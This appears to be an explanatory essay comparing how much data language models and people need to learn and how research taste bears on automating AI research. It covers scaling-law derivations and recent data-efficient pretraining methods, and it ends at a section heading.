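# Sample Efficiency and Research Taste in AI Systems, and What They Mean for Automating AI Research

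## What sample efficiency and research taste are, and where they enter AI research

Sample efficiency is how much competence a learner gains from a given amount of data or experience. Someone who can drive after ten hours of lessons is much more sample-efficient at driving than a program that needs years of recorded journeys. Research taste is the judgment researchers use to pick problems, design experiments and interpret results when no rule gives the answer.

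Sample efficiency and research taste both come up in the debate over whether AI research can be automated, with AI systems doing the work that produces better AI systems. Companies are openly working towards this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of work inside the company, dates the arrival of an "automated research intern" to September 2026. Such a system carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company wants an automated researcher by March 2028. People who expect the move from intern to researcher to be hard tend to say that models learn too little from each experience or lack the judgment to decide what is worth trying.

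### How a language model is made

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a number called a weight. A training algorithm sets the weights by repeatedly comparing the model's output with the desired output and adjusting them to reduce the error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, divides this training into two main stages.

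In pretraining, developers train a network on an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point the model predicts the next token. Researchers measure its errors with a number called the loss, where lower is better. If the model gave the true next token a probability *p*, the loss on that token is −ln *p*, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of one in twenty gives a loss of 3.0. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it produces a base model that has broad knowledge but has not been trained for a particular task.

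Post-training then shapes the base model for use. Much of the recent progress has come from one post-training method, reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and developers reward the good attempts. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, described the usual procedure in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (transcript on Patel's website, titled *Ilya Sutskever*). The model takes thousands or even hundreds of thousands of steps to solve a problem. A grader scores the solution, and that single score becomes the training signal for every step. One complete attempt is called a rollout. The method works best on verifiable tasks, which a computer can score reliably, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a program that must pass a set of tests.

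Long rollouts take a lot of compute relative to what the model learns from them. In the simple version of reinforcement learning, the model learns nothing until the attempt is over, and then only a little. Sutskever expects developers to improve on this with value functions, which estimate partway through how well an attempt is going. For example, a chess player who has just lost a piece for nothing can tell that the move was bad without finishing the game.

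After training, a model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. Anything the model learns during a session is held in its context, which is the text of the conversation plus any files and results added to it.

### Sample efficiency in training and within a session

Training sample efficiency is how much a model learns from each token or rollout while developers are still setting its weights. Models do badly by this measure. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes pretraining as many orders of magnitude less sample-efficient than human learning. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) starts from the same contrast and reports on a competition to train models on roughly as much language as a child encounters.

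In-context learning is learning from the current input, with no change to the weights. For example, a model can write working code in a programming language that appeared after its training once it has read the manual. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, attributes this ability to a broad set of skills that the model develops in training and then uses to adapt quickly to a new task. Models are much closer to people in this kind of learning, though Lee and colleagues still call the gap substantial.

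Researchers can measure learning within a session by how much the loss falls as the context grows. Lee and colleagues built small models that pause at intervals and go back over the latest stretch of text, a procedure they call sleep. With four passes over each stretch, such a model predicted unfamiliar code as well as an ordinary model that had 2.39 times as much preceding code. But it did worse than the ordinary model at the start of a text, where it had little besides its weights to rely on. A model can therefore learn more within a session without having learned more from training, so a claim that models have become more sample-efficient means little unless it is clear which kind of learning improved.

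Neither sense covers continual learning, which is improvement from experience after deployment that lasts once a session ends and its context is gone. Patel distinguished it from sample efficiency when he questioned Sutskever, using mentoring as his example. A senior researcher shows a junior one some code and explains a few decisions, and the junior researcher picks up a way of thinking. The mentor doesn't have to devise a scored exercise for each lesson, as developers do for models.

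### One research project, step by step

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of research judgment, includes a sample task that is a convenient running example. A researcher has a pool of about five billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages and must choose which documents to use to train a small model, with a limit of 500 million tokens. The score is the model's loss on clean text, averaged over the nine languages with equal weight, so Zulu, with 12 million tokens in the pool, counts as much as Mandarin Chinese, with 1.47 billion.

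Before any of this, somebody has to choose the problem. They have to judge that data selection across languages is more promising than a new network design or a better grader, and that studying it is likely to produce findings that also hold for larger models. This judgment depends on research taste, because no dataset can settle the question.

Next the researcher designs an experiment, which also requires taste. The first experiment in the sample is deliberately simple. It gives each language an equal share of about 55.5 million tokens, takes documents in the order they come, filters nothing, and repeats the Zulu and Basque text until their shares are full, which means more than four passes through the Zulu text. This run serves as a baseline, and nobody expects it to score well. A researcher who began with an elaborate filter could not tell whether the filter or the balance of languages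 had produced the result.

The next step is implementation, which means writing the code that builds the selection, fixing its bugs, launching the training script and watching the run for trouble. In TasteVal, a separate coding agent does all this from a description about a paragraph long. The work can be difficult and take most of a week, but it is usually possible to check, for example by confirming that the selection holds the right number of tokens.

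The researcher needs judgment again when the nine losses come back. Suppose the loss for Zulu is poor. The model may have memorised the repeated text, the Zulu pool may consist largely of menus and machine-translated pages, or the result may be partly chance and change on a second run. Each explanation calls for a different next experiment. The researcher might also leave Zulu alone and spend the remaining time on languages where gains are easier, or give up the project. Choosing among these options also takes taste, and the choice starts the loop again.

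Real projects are less orderly. In interviews for the research group Epoch AI, Owen (*Automation of AI R&D*, 2024) found that researchers move back and forth between the steps. A bug in one experiment can set off a smaller loop with its own hypotheses and tests. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists over sixty research tasks under the headings decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. Taste enters mainly when researchers decide, design and analyze; building and running are mostly implementation. The boundary is loose, and people disagree about the tasks that need taste, so the list divides them into narrower ones, such as deciding whether to scale up a particular training recipe.

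Each pass through the loop requires experiment compute, the computing power a laboratory uses for research experiments rather than for serving customers. The sample task allows 40 hours on a single H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, which costs about $100 at the price Jaffe and Sherburn assume. By contrast, Patel cited public estimates that companies like OpenAI spend $5–6 billion a year on experiments. A chip running a pointless experiment is unavailable for a good one, so choosing better experiments can partly substitute for having more chips.

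How much compute a good idea needs is debatable. Sutskever pointed out that no experiment in the 2017 paper on the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, used more than 64 chips of that time. Patel replied that the transformer became widely accepted only as people validated it with more and more compute, and Sutskever agreed.

### The two parts of research taste

The project above required two forms of taste. Problem selection is the ability to judge which questions are worth pursuing, and experimental taste is the ability to design experiments and draw conclusions once the problem is fixed. Jaffe and Sherburn make this distinction because their benchmark tests only experimental taste, with the problem supplied in every task. Other writers use the word more loosely. *TastyBench*, a research update from December 2025, defines taste as the intuitions and good judgment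 behind a researcher's decisions throughout the research process. The narrower terms are useful because a model that excels at a 40-hour project on data selection could still be very bad at judging whether data selection is worth that time.

Some researchers doubt that taste can be separated from implementation. One of Owen's interviewees held that when something has never been done before, writing the code oneself is part of the research, because it forces the researcher to notice every decision and remember it when something breaks. TasteVal partially tests this idea. Jaffe and Sherburn had Anthropic's model Opus 4.8 attempt their tasks both by describing experiments to a coding agent and by writing and running everything itself, and found no statistically significant difference in its efficiency. Separating taste from implementation therefore seems to make little difference on short tasks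 with quick, clear scores, but the interviewee was thinking of longer work without such scores.

When Patel asked Sutskever what research taste is, he described his own and said that other researchers work differently. He looks for ideas that are simple and beautiful and that draw on the brain in the right way, keeping what is fundamental (many neurons, learning from experience) and ignoring what is incidental, such as the brain's folds. When an idea has enough of these qualities, he forms what he calls a top-down belief in it. If an experiment then fails, the idea may be wrong or the code may have a bug, and the researcher often can't tell which from the data alone. The researcher relies on the belief to decide whether to keep debugging or drop the idea. Taste is therefore partly a willingness to disregard evidence for a while, which is hard to teach with a grader that scores results. Sutskever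 also expected diminishing returns from copies of himself, because research benefits from people who think differently, so he did not treat taste as a single scale on which everyone should score high.

### Where the idea of missing faculties came from

Owen's 2024 interviews are an early source for the view that AI would take over research unevenly. He spoke for an hour each with eight researchers and engineers, four of whom had helped develop large language models. He asked what their work involved and which parts AI might do. The table sorts their answers by whether they concern taste or implementation.

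| Kind of work | Faculty | Ease of automation, judged in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| High-level planning and research direction | Taste (problem selection) | Harder |
| Detailed planning of experiments | Taste (experimental) | Unclear |
| Writing prototype code | Implementation | Easier |
| Making existing systems faster or larger | Implementation | Unclear |
| Debugging | Implementation | Easier |
| Organizing training across many machines | Implementation | Unclear |
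| Monitoring training runs | Implementation | Easier |
| Analyzing results | Taste (experimental) | Harder |

All eight expected automation over the following five years to centre on implementation. They named reliability, open-ended planning, reasoning over long material, deep reasoning and novelty as the obstacles, most of which affect forming hypotheses and interpreting results. Six stressed that planning matters enormously to a project even though it takes little dedicated time, while engineering and debugging take up most of the working day. One explained that choosing a dull topic makes the rest of the project dull too.

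The sample was only eight people, and they disagreed widely about speed. Two thought AI would have a modest effect on research. The two most optimistic predicted that within five years agents would write code and run experiments from plain-language descriptions. The coding agent in TasteVal was doing this two years after the interviews. The interviewees' ranking of difficulty has held up better than most of their timelines.

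In his interview, Sutskever said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and he regarded this as more fundamental than any shortcoming of reinforcement learning. He was trying to explain why the models of 2025 scored so well on hard tests but, when asked to fix a bug, might introduce a second one and then bring back the first. He compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and another who practises for only 100 hours and also does very well. Patel and Sutskever agreed that the second student would have the better career, and Sutskever thought that models are an even more extreme version of the first.

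One objection is that evolution has already equipped people to learn. Sutskever accepted this for vision and movement. A teenager can learn to drive in ten hours partly because even a five-year-old recognises cars. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them, and people learn those efficiently too, so he concluded that humans have a better learning method. The argument is suggestive but not conclusive. General abilities that evolved for other purposes could also help with mathematics, and Sutskever declined to describe the principle he believes is missing, because companies no longer discuss such ideas freely. He also allowed that neurons might do more computing than people think, which would make the gap harder to close. He forecast that a system that learns as well as a human would take 5 to 20 years.

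Poor sample efficiency might hold back automated research because a system working on a new question has only a few results to learn from, each of which takes substantial resources to produce, whereas a model in training gets a great many scored attempts. Poor research taste might also hold it back, since a system can implement every experiment perfectly and still use all its compute on experiments that were not worth running.

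AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so attention has shifted from implementation to judgment. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take a growing share of researchers' effort and become bottlenecks, along with compute. Its people still set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, and high-level planning accounts for a minimal fraction of the tokens its coding agents produce. That fraction is weak evidence that models cannot plan, because Owen's interviewees also spent little of their time planning, and a decision to abandon a project may be only one sentence long.

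## How much more data models need than people

### Words heard and tokens read

Patel's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay of June 2026, estimates that a person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in roughly 200 million words by adulthood. Eighteen years at 16 waking hours a day is about 105,000 hours, which gives 210 million words. Patel compares this with the tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens used to train frontier models (the most capable ones at any time) and calls the difference close to a million-fold.

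A million is the top of the range, and the ratio depends on which figures one picks for models and for people. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, lists several training-set sizes that developers have published, including 15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3.1 and 40 trillion for its Llama 4 Scout. It also uses a smaller figure for people, about 100 million words by the age of 12.

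| Training text | Ratio to an adult's 200 million words | Ratio to a 12-year-old's 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion tokens (bottom of Patel's range) | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| 15 trillion (Llama 3.1) | 75,000 | 150,000 |
| 40 trillion (Llama 4 Scout) | 200,000 | 400,000 |
| 100 trillion | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |

A token averages about four characters, a little less than a word, so converting a person's words into tokens would lower every ratio by perhaps a quarter, which hardly matters at this scale. In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, the developmental psychologist Michael Frank (2023) put the difference at 10,000 to 100,000 times.

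These ratios compare only the amount of data. Using them to compare sample efficiency assumes that the person and the model end up about equally competent, and much of the disagreement is over whether that assumption makes sense.

### Practice at a single skill

Patel's second comparison is driving, which a teenager learns with about 20 hours of practice. According to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles autonomously, and Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion with its supervised self-driving software. At 30 miles an hour, 20 hours of practice is 600 miles. Waymo's total is about 330,000 times that, and Tesla's is about 17 million times.

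Teenagers also have about 16 years of experience of how objects move. Patel counts those years as training data and says a gap of at least three to four orders of magnitude remains. Tesla's mileage fits that estimate, since 16 years contain about 93,000 waking hours and Tesla's miles represent about 330 million hours, or 3,600 times as many. Waymo's real miles represent only about 70 times as many hours as the teenager's, though the company also trains on billions of simulated miles. The mileage figures don't show how much of the recorded driving either company used for training.

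Part of the driving gap may also come from the limited memory of the car's computer. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* points out that Tesla's Hardware 4 has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion weights. The human brain has around 150 trillion synapses, the connections between its neurons, or over 4,000 times as many. A small network may need a lot of data to make up for its size.

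Steven Byrnes, who writes on neuroscience and AI safety, replied to the essay that no known algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years on videos, books and virtual worlds and then learn to drive from 30 hours of lessons. He argued that if one existed, somebody would have used it, because it would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did. The essay's author gave about a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing algorithm could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. That estimate still allows for far more driving than 20 hours.

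Games show a similar difference. A person can become competitive at the strategy game StarCraft II in well under a year. DeepMind's AlphaStar learned from about 18 years of recorded human play and then played against itself for the equivalent of 13,300 years.

Reinforcement learning is the closest thing language models have to practice. Patel observes that a student might work through a textbook problem once or twice, while a common training algorithm has the model produce hundreds to thousands of rollouts for each task. Models also train on many tasks, and Patel says each skill, even polishing a Word document, takes at least hundreds of human experts to write sample answers and scoring guides and explain their reasoning.

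The rollouts differ from text because the model generates them itself. Patel describes reinforcement learning as a way of making data, in which the developer uses compute to find good attempts. Many of the thousand rollouts are therefore just part of that search. The human experts are more comparable to a student's teachers, and it is hard to imagine a student needing hundreds of teachers to learn one piece of office software.

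### Evolution as pretraining

The objection that evolution has already prepared people to learn applies to the data comparison too. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, raised it in February 2026 in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei*. A language model begins with random weights, whereas a baby's brain already has regions wired to particular inputs and outputs. Amodei placed pretraining between evolution and a person's own learning, which would make childhood alone an unfair comparison. He still called the difference in sample efficiency real and puzzling, though he guessed it probably does not matter.

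Patel answers that the genome is too small for evolution to have handed down anything like a trained network. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, with only 1–2% of it coding for proteins, while the weights of a frontier model take up terabytes. His figure for the genome is too high, because three billion base pairs at two bits each come to about 0.75 gigabytes. He thinks evolution found good settings for the learning process and good loss functions, which are the quantities the brain learns to reduce. The brain's connections would still have to form from one lifetime's data.

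This argument rules out inheriting a brain connection by connection, but people could still inherit something compact that speeds up all later learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, argues that evolution supplies a lot of knowledge, or the seeds of it, in very few bits. For instance, an inborn tendency to look at faces would take little information to specify and could steer years of learning.

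Some experimental evidence suggests that people rely heavily on what they already know. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes a 2018 study in which Dubey and colleagues had people play a simple platform game. When the researchers masked the main visual cues to objects, the time to finish rose from under 2 minutes to over 20, and players explored almost at random. The researchers also tested a learning program on a smaller, related game. It hardly slowed down when they removed the cues to what objects were and what they were for, because it had never used them.

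The players brought years of experience with ladders, keys and falling, so the study cannot separate inherited knowledge from learned knowledge. Patel's comparison already counts the waking years in which the players learned, so only the inherited part can explain the data gap.

Patel's second reply is harder to answer. If evolution accounts for all the trillions of tokens in pretraining, then a pretrained model has caught up with a person at the start of adult life and should need about as little data to learn the next skill. An educated person does not need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language, yet developers still collect large amounts of expert data to teach models each new skill. Sutskever's point about how efficiently people learn mathematics and programming supports Patel's argument.

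Amodei instead thinks the expert data is meant to provide breadth. GPT-1, which OpenAI trained on a narrow range of literary text, did not generalise well to other kinds of writing. GPT-2 generalised better after training on a broad sample of the internet. He expects the same from reinforcement learning as developers add more kinds of task. If he is right, each additional skill should need less data than the one before, which developers could measure.

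### What children see and touch

Children also learn from far more than words. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, estimated in 2024 that the two million fibres of the optic nerves, each carrying 10 bytes a second, deliver over a petabyte to a child by the age of four. That was about 57 times the size of a training set of 10 trillion tokens. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* revises the comparison. Measurements on guinea-pig retinas suggest that each fibre carries about 10 bits a second, an eighth of LeCun's figure. The two eyes also mostly see the same scene, and training sets have grown to 40 trillion tokens. Even with these changes, the eyes of a 12-year-old have sent the brain roughly 15 times as much information as the training text contains.

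Gwern (2024), in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, calls the raw bit rate meaningless, because most of what people see is predictable from what they saw a moment earlier. Someone sitting in front of a computer screen receives many bits but almost no new information. Attempts to measure the content of an image usually give a few hundred or a few thousand tokens. If a child takes in one new picture a second, at 250 tokens each, the total by age 12 is about 50 billion. Patel allows tens to hundreds of billions of tokens for the senses by adulthood, which is similar. The raw-bit and token counts differ by a factor of more than 10,000, so the choice between them determines whether models appear to need more data than people. If a person takes in 100 billion tokens, a model trained on 10 to 100 trillion has had 100 to 1,000 times as much.

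Evidence from blind and deaf people helps avoid the counting problem. Byrnes estimates that over 99% of the sensory data reaching the brain is visual, though he admits that the calculation is controversial. He says that people blind from birth, who get none of this visual data, are about as intelligent and competent as anyone else, except where sight is directly relevant, and he says the same of deafblind people. Gwern is a little more guarded. He says deafness and blindness can leave people much worse at language tasks, but their fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, is often normal. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words, though he gives no count of signed language.

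These cases are strong evidence that the sheer volume of sensory data is not the explanation, though the senses may still play a smaller role. A blind child still handles objects, moves around and gets replies when she speaks, and she may learn as much from a little of this experience as from a great deal of text.

Frank's possible explanations include children's existing concepts, their use of several senses, and the interactive, social nature of their language. In theory, learners who choose what to look at or ask about can need far fewer examples. Gwern accepts the theory but doubts that children behave this way. He says they watch the same video hundreds of times, and that he spent weeks of his own childhood making Mario jump into a pit to hear the sound effect.

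### The size of the brain

Larger models reach a given loss with less data, so people may learn efficiently because their brains are large. Patel estimates that the brain has 100 trillion synapses and that frontier models have roughly 5 trillion parameters. If one synapse is equivalent to one parameter, the brain is 20 times bigger. A formula can help answer whether size could close the gap.

The formula comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, ranging from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and found that the final loss closely followed

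L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the penalty for having a finite model, and the third is the penalty for having finite data. Researchers call this the Chinchilla scaling law, after a model with 70 billion parameters that the team trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

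Training takes about C = 6ND arithmetic operations, so on a fixed budget a bigger model means fewer tokens. To find the best balance, substitute D = C/(6N) into the formula and set the derivative with respect to N to zero. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) goes through the algebra, which comes down to

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At the optimum, the model penalty is β/α times the data penalty, so the two add up to (1 + β/α) × B/D^β. In practice, α and β are close, so the penalties are about equal.

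Now let N grow without limit. The model penalty disappears, which leaves room for a larger data penalty at the same total loss. Call the smaller number of tokens D′. It has to satisfy

B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β

and therefore

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

An infinitely large model saves the same proportion of data at every scale, because that proportion depends only on the two exponents and not on A, B, E or the compute budget.

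There are several estimates of those exponents. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours on a published chart, refitted the formula, and found that the original fit was poor. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded the numbers they printed, and their fitting program had stopped before it reached the best answer, a mistake they later confirmed. The original fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the new one implies about 20, the ratio Chinchilla itself used. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) gives a third fit, to a different collection of web text, and holds the two exponents equal.

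| Fit | α | β | Data saved by an infinitely large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (2022), before rounding | 0.3392 | 0.2849 | 8.5 times |
| Re-estimate from the chart (2024) | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 7.1 times |
| Different web text (2023) | 0.3527 | 0.3527 | 7.1 times |

Patel's figure of "a factor of ~10" is slightly high. The re-estimate stays between about 6 and 8.5 if either exponent is moved by two standard errors. Patel also says that different constants would not change the nature of the result, which is true for these fits but not for all possible ones. If both exponents were 0.1, the saving would be a factor of 2^10, or about 1,000.

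With the re-estimated constants, a compute-optimal model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens has a data penalty of 0.075 and a model penalty of 0.079, on top of an E of 1.817. Even an infinitely large model would need about 200 billion tokens to reach the same loss, a thousand times the 200 million words a person takes in. A model 20 times larger, the size Patel's figures suggest for the brain, would need about a quarter of the original data.

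Nobody knows how many parameters equal one synapse. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* cites work from 2021 in which researchers needed a network of five to eight layers to imitate a detailed simulation of a single neuron from the cortex. This uncertainty doesn't affect the argument, because even an infinite number of parameters would reduce the data a model needs by only a factor of seven or eight. After that reduction, models would still need roughly 6,000 to 140,000 times as much text as people. Gwern also doubts that size explains the gap, because people can lose a large part of the brain early in life and still develop surprisingly well.

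Among other things, the derivation assumes a compute-optimal model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers deliberately train many models on far more data than is compute-optimal, to get a small model that takes less compute to run. Enlarging the network would save more data for these models than for a compute-optimal one. For a model with 10 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the re-estimated formula gives a saving of about 140 times. The assumption is more reasonable for the largest models. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with Patel's 5 trillion parameters would need 100 trillion tokens, which is within his range for training data.

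The formula also describes only transformers trained in one way on one kind of text. A different learner would have different constants. Patel likewise concludes that humans are on a different scaling curve, and on this point the derivation supports him. It shows that size alone does not make a present-day model learn like a human, and it sets no limit on what a better learning method could do.

The data term also assumes a single pass over fresh text. People reread, rehearse and remember, and models can likewise gain from going over the same text a few times. This repetition is one of several methods that reduce the need for new data.

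Extrapolating to an infinite N is the least secure step. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula closely matches the data it was fitted to but predicts less accurately the further researchers extrapolate from small training runs to large ones. The models in the experiments were trained on between 5 and 500 billion tokens, usually several per parameter, whereas an adult has heard about one word for every 500,000 synapses. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter because some had losses up to 70% higher than other models with similar compute. If those runs are a guide, a huge model trained on very little data would do worse than the formula predicts, and the true saving would be smaller than seven times.

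### Whether people and models are learning the same thing

The derivation holds the loss constant, and one reader of Patel's essay objected that people would do terribly by that measure. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) supports the objection. The researchers asked 60 people to guess the next token in passages of web text, showing them the right answer after each guess. The participants were right 29% of the time, and GPT-3 56%. A model with only 125 million parameters beat every participant. Practice didn't help much. Seven people made over 500 guesses, which took about five hours, and scored no better than the rest.

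Models are trained to assign probabilities to tokens, not only to pick the most likely one, so the researchers also estimated human loss indirectly by asking people for the relative odds of two candidate tokens. People again did worse than GPT-2-large, a small OpenAI model from 2019. Some of the difference arises because people aren't used to the way software splits text into tokens. When the researchers counted only whole-word tokens, the gap in accuracy narrowed considerably.

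Measured by loss, the model that matches an adult is GPT-2-large, an old, small model trained on a small fraction of the data used today, so most of the million-fold gap disappears. But GPT-2-large is clearly less competent than an adult. A model can lower its loss by learning which surname follows a first name or how a website words its copyright notice, while whether an argument holds together has little effect on loss. Comparing people and models at equal loss therefore understates how much people learn from their data, while comparing an adult with a frontier model overstates it, because the model has learned many things that the adult has not.

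This second fault is the critics' best point. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) suggests that models may beat people at prediction partly because they store more general knowledge. No one could learn the contents of a law library, a medical school and most public software from 200 million words, however well they learned, because those words would not contain all the facts. Models need some of the extra trillions of tokens to learn this wider range of facts. Developers have also had little reason to use less text while it was plentiful.

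It is unclear how much of the gap in data needs exists because models learn about more subjects than people do. Sutskever told Patel that a 15-year-old knows much less than a model but somehow knows it more deeply, and would not make the mistakes that models make. If he is right, models need many examples even of things that people learn from a few, and a narrower training set would not fix that.

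Another reader of Patel's essay pointed out that skill need not rise in step with falling loss. A much larger model might cross some threshold and begin to learn new tasks far more quickly, from its context or from reinforcement learning, even if it needed nearly as much pretraining data as before. The Chinchilla formula can't be used to test this, because it has no term for how fast a model learns after pretraining. Such a threshold is possible, but nobody has located one.

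Gwern draws on narrow tests that compare networks with people or animals on more equal terms. Researchers have given models a grammar book for a language that was new to them, trained them on what one child saw and heard, and compared vision networks with chicks raised in virtual reality. In his reading, networks in such tests learn from small amounts of data roughly as well as humans and animals do, and he finds it mysterious that the same kind of network needs trillions of tokens in pretraining. The breadth of material covered in pretraining would be a natural explanation. Breadth explains much less about reinforcement learning, where a model already trained on most of the internet still makes hundreds of attempts at a single problem.

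## Whether models are learning from less

Researchers have a practical reason to want models that need less text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that pretraining compute grows about fourfold a year while web text grows by 3%. A laboratory that runs out of good text can still use more compute to train on the text it has. It can also accept that training uses text inefficiently and rely on the finished model to learn quickly from what users give it.

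### Spending more compute on the same text

The simplest method is to train on the same text again. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* found that training for about four passes over the same text works nearly as well as training on the same amount of fresh text, and that further passes soon add little. After many passes a model overfits, meaning it memorises its training text and its loss on new text starts to rise.

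Kim and colleagues tested how good a model a developer could train with 200 million tokens of web text and unlimited compute. The text comes to about 150 million words, somewhat less than Patel's estimate for an adult. Ordinary training reached a loss of 3.75 at best, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

They reduced the overfitting with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step and so discourages the model from memorising. The best setting for their largest models was about 30 times the usual one. Larger models then did better again, and the loss followed

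L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

where N is the number of parameters in billions. The 3.43 is the estimated loss of an infinitely large model.

Kim and colleagues reduced the loss further with ensembles, training several models from different random starting weights and averaging their predictions. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models had a lower loss than the 3.43 estimated for a single model of unlimited size. For an ensemble with unlimited members of unlimited size, the estimated loss was 3.17. One theory of why ensembles help is that text contains several clues to the next word, and a single model tends to rely on only some of them, while separately trained models pick up different ones.

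Researchers express such gains as data by fitting a curve, L = E + A/D^α, to the baseline method's losses and finding the number of tokens D′ at which the baseline would match the new loss. The gain is D′/D, where D is the number of tokens the new method used. An ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models had a 3.75-fold gain, and the theoretical limit was 5.17-fold. The lower figure is safer because it comes from models the researchers trained.

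Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute because every member has to process every token. Distillation reduces this compute by training one small model, the student, on the output of a teacher, which can be a larger model or an ensemble. A student with 300 million parameters kept 83% of the improvement from an eight-model ensemble. Even a student the same size as its single-model teacher outperformed it, as long as the student's training text still included the real documents.

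The largest gains come from NanoGPT Slowrun, a contest that allows 100 million tokens and any amount of compute. In March, Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reported that an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total had matched what a standard model would learn from a billion tokens, a tenfold gain. By June, *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) had raised the gain to 12.9 times.

Their method produces a large ensemble without training each member from scratch. They train a few models for a long time and save a copy of each after every two passes through the text. At the start of each two-pass cycle, they raise the learning rate (the size of the adjustments to the weights) to push the model away from its previous solution, then lower it so the model settles into a new one. After a warm-up, each copy also learns to match the probabilities that the previous copy gave to every possible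 next token, which carry more information than the correct token alone. They use a small sample of unseen text to decide how much each copy should count.

The gains from more passes over the data diminish quickly. With 256 passes in total, the method matched what the standard model would achieve with about 12 times the data, and 960 passes raised that only to 12.9 times. The longer run processed 96 billion tokens to match what the standard model would achieve with about 1.3 billion fresh ones.

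### Rewritten text and better training methods

Developers can also use a model to produce more training text. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) had Meta's Llama 3.1 8B rewrite each document in a 200-million-token collection up to 32 times, in the style of a Wikipedia article. Adding the rewrites had the same effect as having 1.48 times as much data. Joining all the versions of a document into one long text raised this to 1.64 times. The best method, which inserted explanations of how each part of a document led to the next, raised it to 1.80 times.

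A weakness of this result is that the student may be picking up some of what Llama 3.1 learned from its own 15 trillion training tokens. The researchers argue that this isn't the whole explanation, partly because other work has found that models can improve by training on their own rewrites. But they didn't train a generator on the same 200 million tokens, which would have settled the question.

Other methods change the training task. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the model a second copy of each passage with random tokens hidden and train it to predict the next token, which makes memorising the exact wording less useful. They estimate that adding this to strong weight decay helps about as much as having 1.3 times the data.

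Their experiments also show how much these figures depend on the baseline. Earlier studies had found that diffusion language models, which learn by filling in hidden tokens, gained more from repeated text than ordinary models, which predict text from left to right. Xu and colleagues reproduced the result, with a loss of 3.60 for the diffusion model and 3.88 for the ordinary one. With strong weight decay on both, the diffusion model's loss was 3.48 and the ordinary model's was 3.42, so most of the apparent advantage had come from poor tuning of the ordinary model.

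Changes to the network can also help models learn from less text. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) describes a model that reuses its computation from the previous token when it processes the next one. An ordinary model of the same size would need 1.38 times as many tokens to match it. But the method uses about 25% more compute in training. If fresh text is available, spending that extra compute on a larger ordinary model works about as well.

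It is harder to tell whether better optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights, let models learn from less text. One called Muon became known through the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to reach a set loss as fast as possible, and developers of large models such as Kimi K2 have since adopted it. The speedrun measures training time, so its results do not show how much text an optimizer saves.

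| Method | Real text used | Gain in data |
|---|---|---|
| Five-model ensemble with strong weight decay (Kim and colleagues, 2025) | 200 million tokens | 3.75 times |
| Slowrun ensemble (Q Labs) | 100 million | 10 times |
| Slowrun ensemble of saved copies (Mandal and colleagues) | 100 million | 12.9 times |
| Rewritten and extended documents (Kim and colleagues, 2026) | 200 million, plus a generator trained on 15 trillion | 1.48 to 1.80 times |
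| Hidden tokens (Xu and colleagues) | 200–400 million | 1.3 times |

The baselines differ, so the table does not show a steady improvement from 3.75 to 12.9. The Slowrun entries are compared with a standard small model, and the hidden-token method with one that already used strong weight decay.

### Training on a child's share of words

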